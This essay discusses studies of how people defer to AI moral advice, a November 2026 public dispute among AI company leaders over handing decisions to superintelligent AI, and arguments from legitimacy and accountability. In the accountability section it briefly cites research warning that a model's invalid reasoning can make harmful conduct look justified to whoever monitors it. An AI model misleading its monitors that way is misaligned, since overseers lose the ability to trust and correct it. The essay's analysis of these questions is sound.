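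Trusting AI advice less does not necessarily mean being less influenced by it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, some of it selfish and some unselfish, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read unselfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced their answers.

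In a second study, 490 people first talked to a chatbot that gave either useful advice or nonsense. The nonsense version told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project to try daily interpretive dance. Participants thought much less of this version, but when it later advised them about a laptop or a used car, it influenced them about as much as the useful one did. In a third study, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations with none, although absurd reasons seemed to make them less persuasive.

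Ethan Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model one answer at a time, as long as the answer seems good enough. They argue that if the reasons were changing participants' minds, good reasons should have worked better than none. That is plausible but not certain, because anyone told to keep a promise to an uncle can easily think of the reasons themselves. The dilemmas were also about invented people, and participants might be harder to persuade about their own marriage. Still, the experiments suggest that someone who says they would never trust a chatbot's moral advice may be influenced by it anyway.

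### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should let machines make important decisions. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. They reason that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with driving, which they say people should do much less if statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

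Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called the first "a terrible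 idea" and described his view of the second as mixed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems from the headlines. Castro notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei complaining that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Every company in the dispute, including Anthropic, sells systems that take over work from people, so each has a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

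Amodei's distinction works for clear cases, but many decisions fall on both sides of it. Deciding whether one defendant should wait for trial at home is a task, but a machine that decided every bail case in New York would be governing part of the city's life, even if it completed one task at a time. Even a driverless car needs a policy on how much to slow down near a school, and somebody has to weigh the children's safety against the passengers' time.

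### Judging better and having the right to decide

Mills also reports an earlier remark by Amodei that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. This separates the claim that someone would make better decisions from the claim that they have the right to make them, which were often treated as one claim in the dispute. A retired chief executive in the next town might run the lunch club better than its five trustees, but that gives her no right to spend its grant.

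People who argue that a machine should decide because it judges better are assuming that a decision belongs to whoever would make it best. This assumption is fairly plausible for driving, because nearly everyone on the road wants to arrive alive and crash records show which driver is safer. It is much less plausible for a national budget, because people disagree about what the money is for.

The argument from legitimacy is that people are entitled to settle their common aims themselves, even if they do it badly. Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient. One reply is that people can delegate decisions without giving up that right. Many elected governments let a central bank set interest rates, and a parliament could give a machine a similar job if parliament could take the job back. This reply works only while parliament can do so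 in practice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament that no longer understood these subjects would still have the legal power to take the job back but would have little idea when to use it.

Another reply is that bad decisions often hurt people who had no part in making them. A pedestrian killed by a careless driver has not benefited from the driver's self-determination. The argument from legitimacy is therefore stronger when Maya is choosing between law and music than when a driver refuses to let a machine drive. But it still has some force in the case of driving, because pedestrians and drivers are entitled to a say, through their government, in whether to restrict human driving.

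The argument from accountability is that people affected by a decision need someone who can explain it, correct it and face consequences for getting it wrong. Defenders of machine decisions can reply that the law could hold the company or the user responsible, and that a machine can keep a fuller record of its reasoning than most officials do. Järviniemi and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such records, warning that a model's invalid reasoning can make harmful conduct look justified to whoever is monitoring the model.

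Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't solve the problem either if they approve whatever the machine recommends. They would take the blame without having done any of the judging. Myers and Everett's participants did blame people more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's.

Philosophers have also objected to moral deference itself, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. Landes and colleagues summarise their objections, including that people who defer do not grow morally, add less to their community's moral life and are not true to themselves. These objections apply equally to deferring to a priest or an ethics professor. Landes and colleagues recommend that people weigh the reasons a model gives and make up their own minds, in which case it matters much less whether the model is trustworthy.

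That is sensible advice for the trustees, who can check a chatbot's reasons against the funder's letter. It helps less if a machine is right for reasons people cannot follow, the case Bostrom had in mind when he argued for deferring to a superintelligence. Anyone who accepted only reasons they understood would then reject some good advice. But Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, warn that greater intelligence does not necessarily make a machine more moral.
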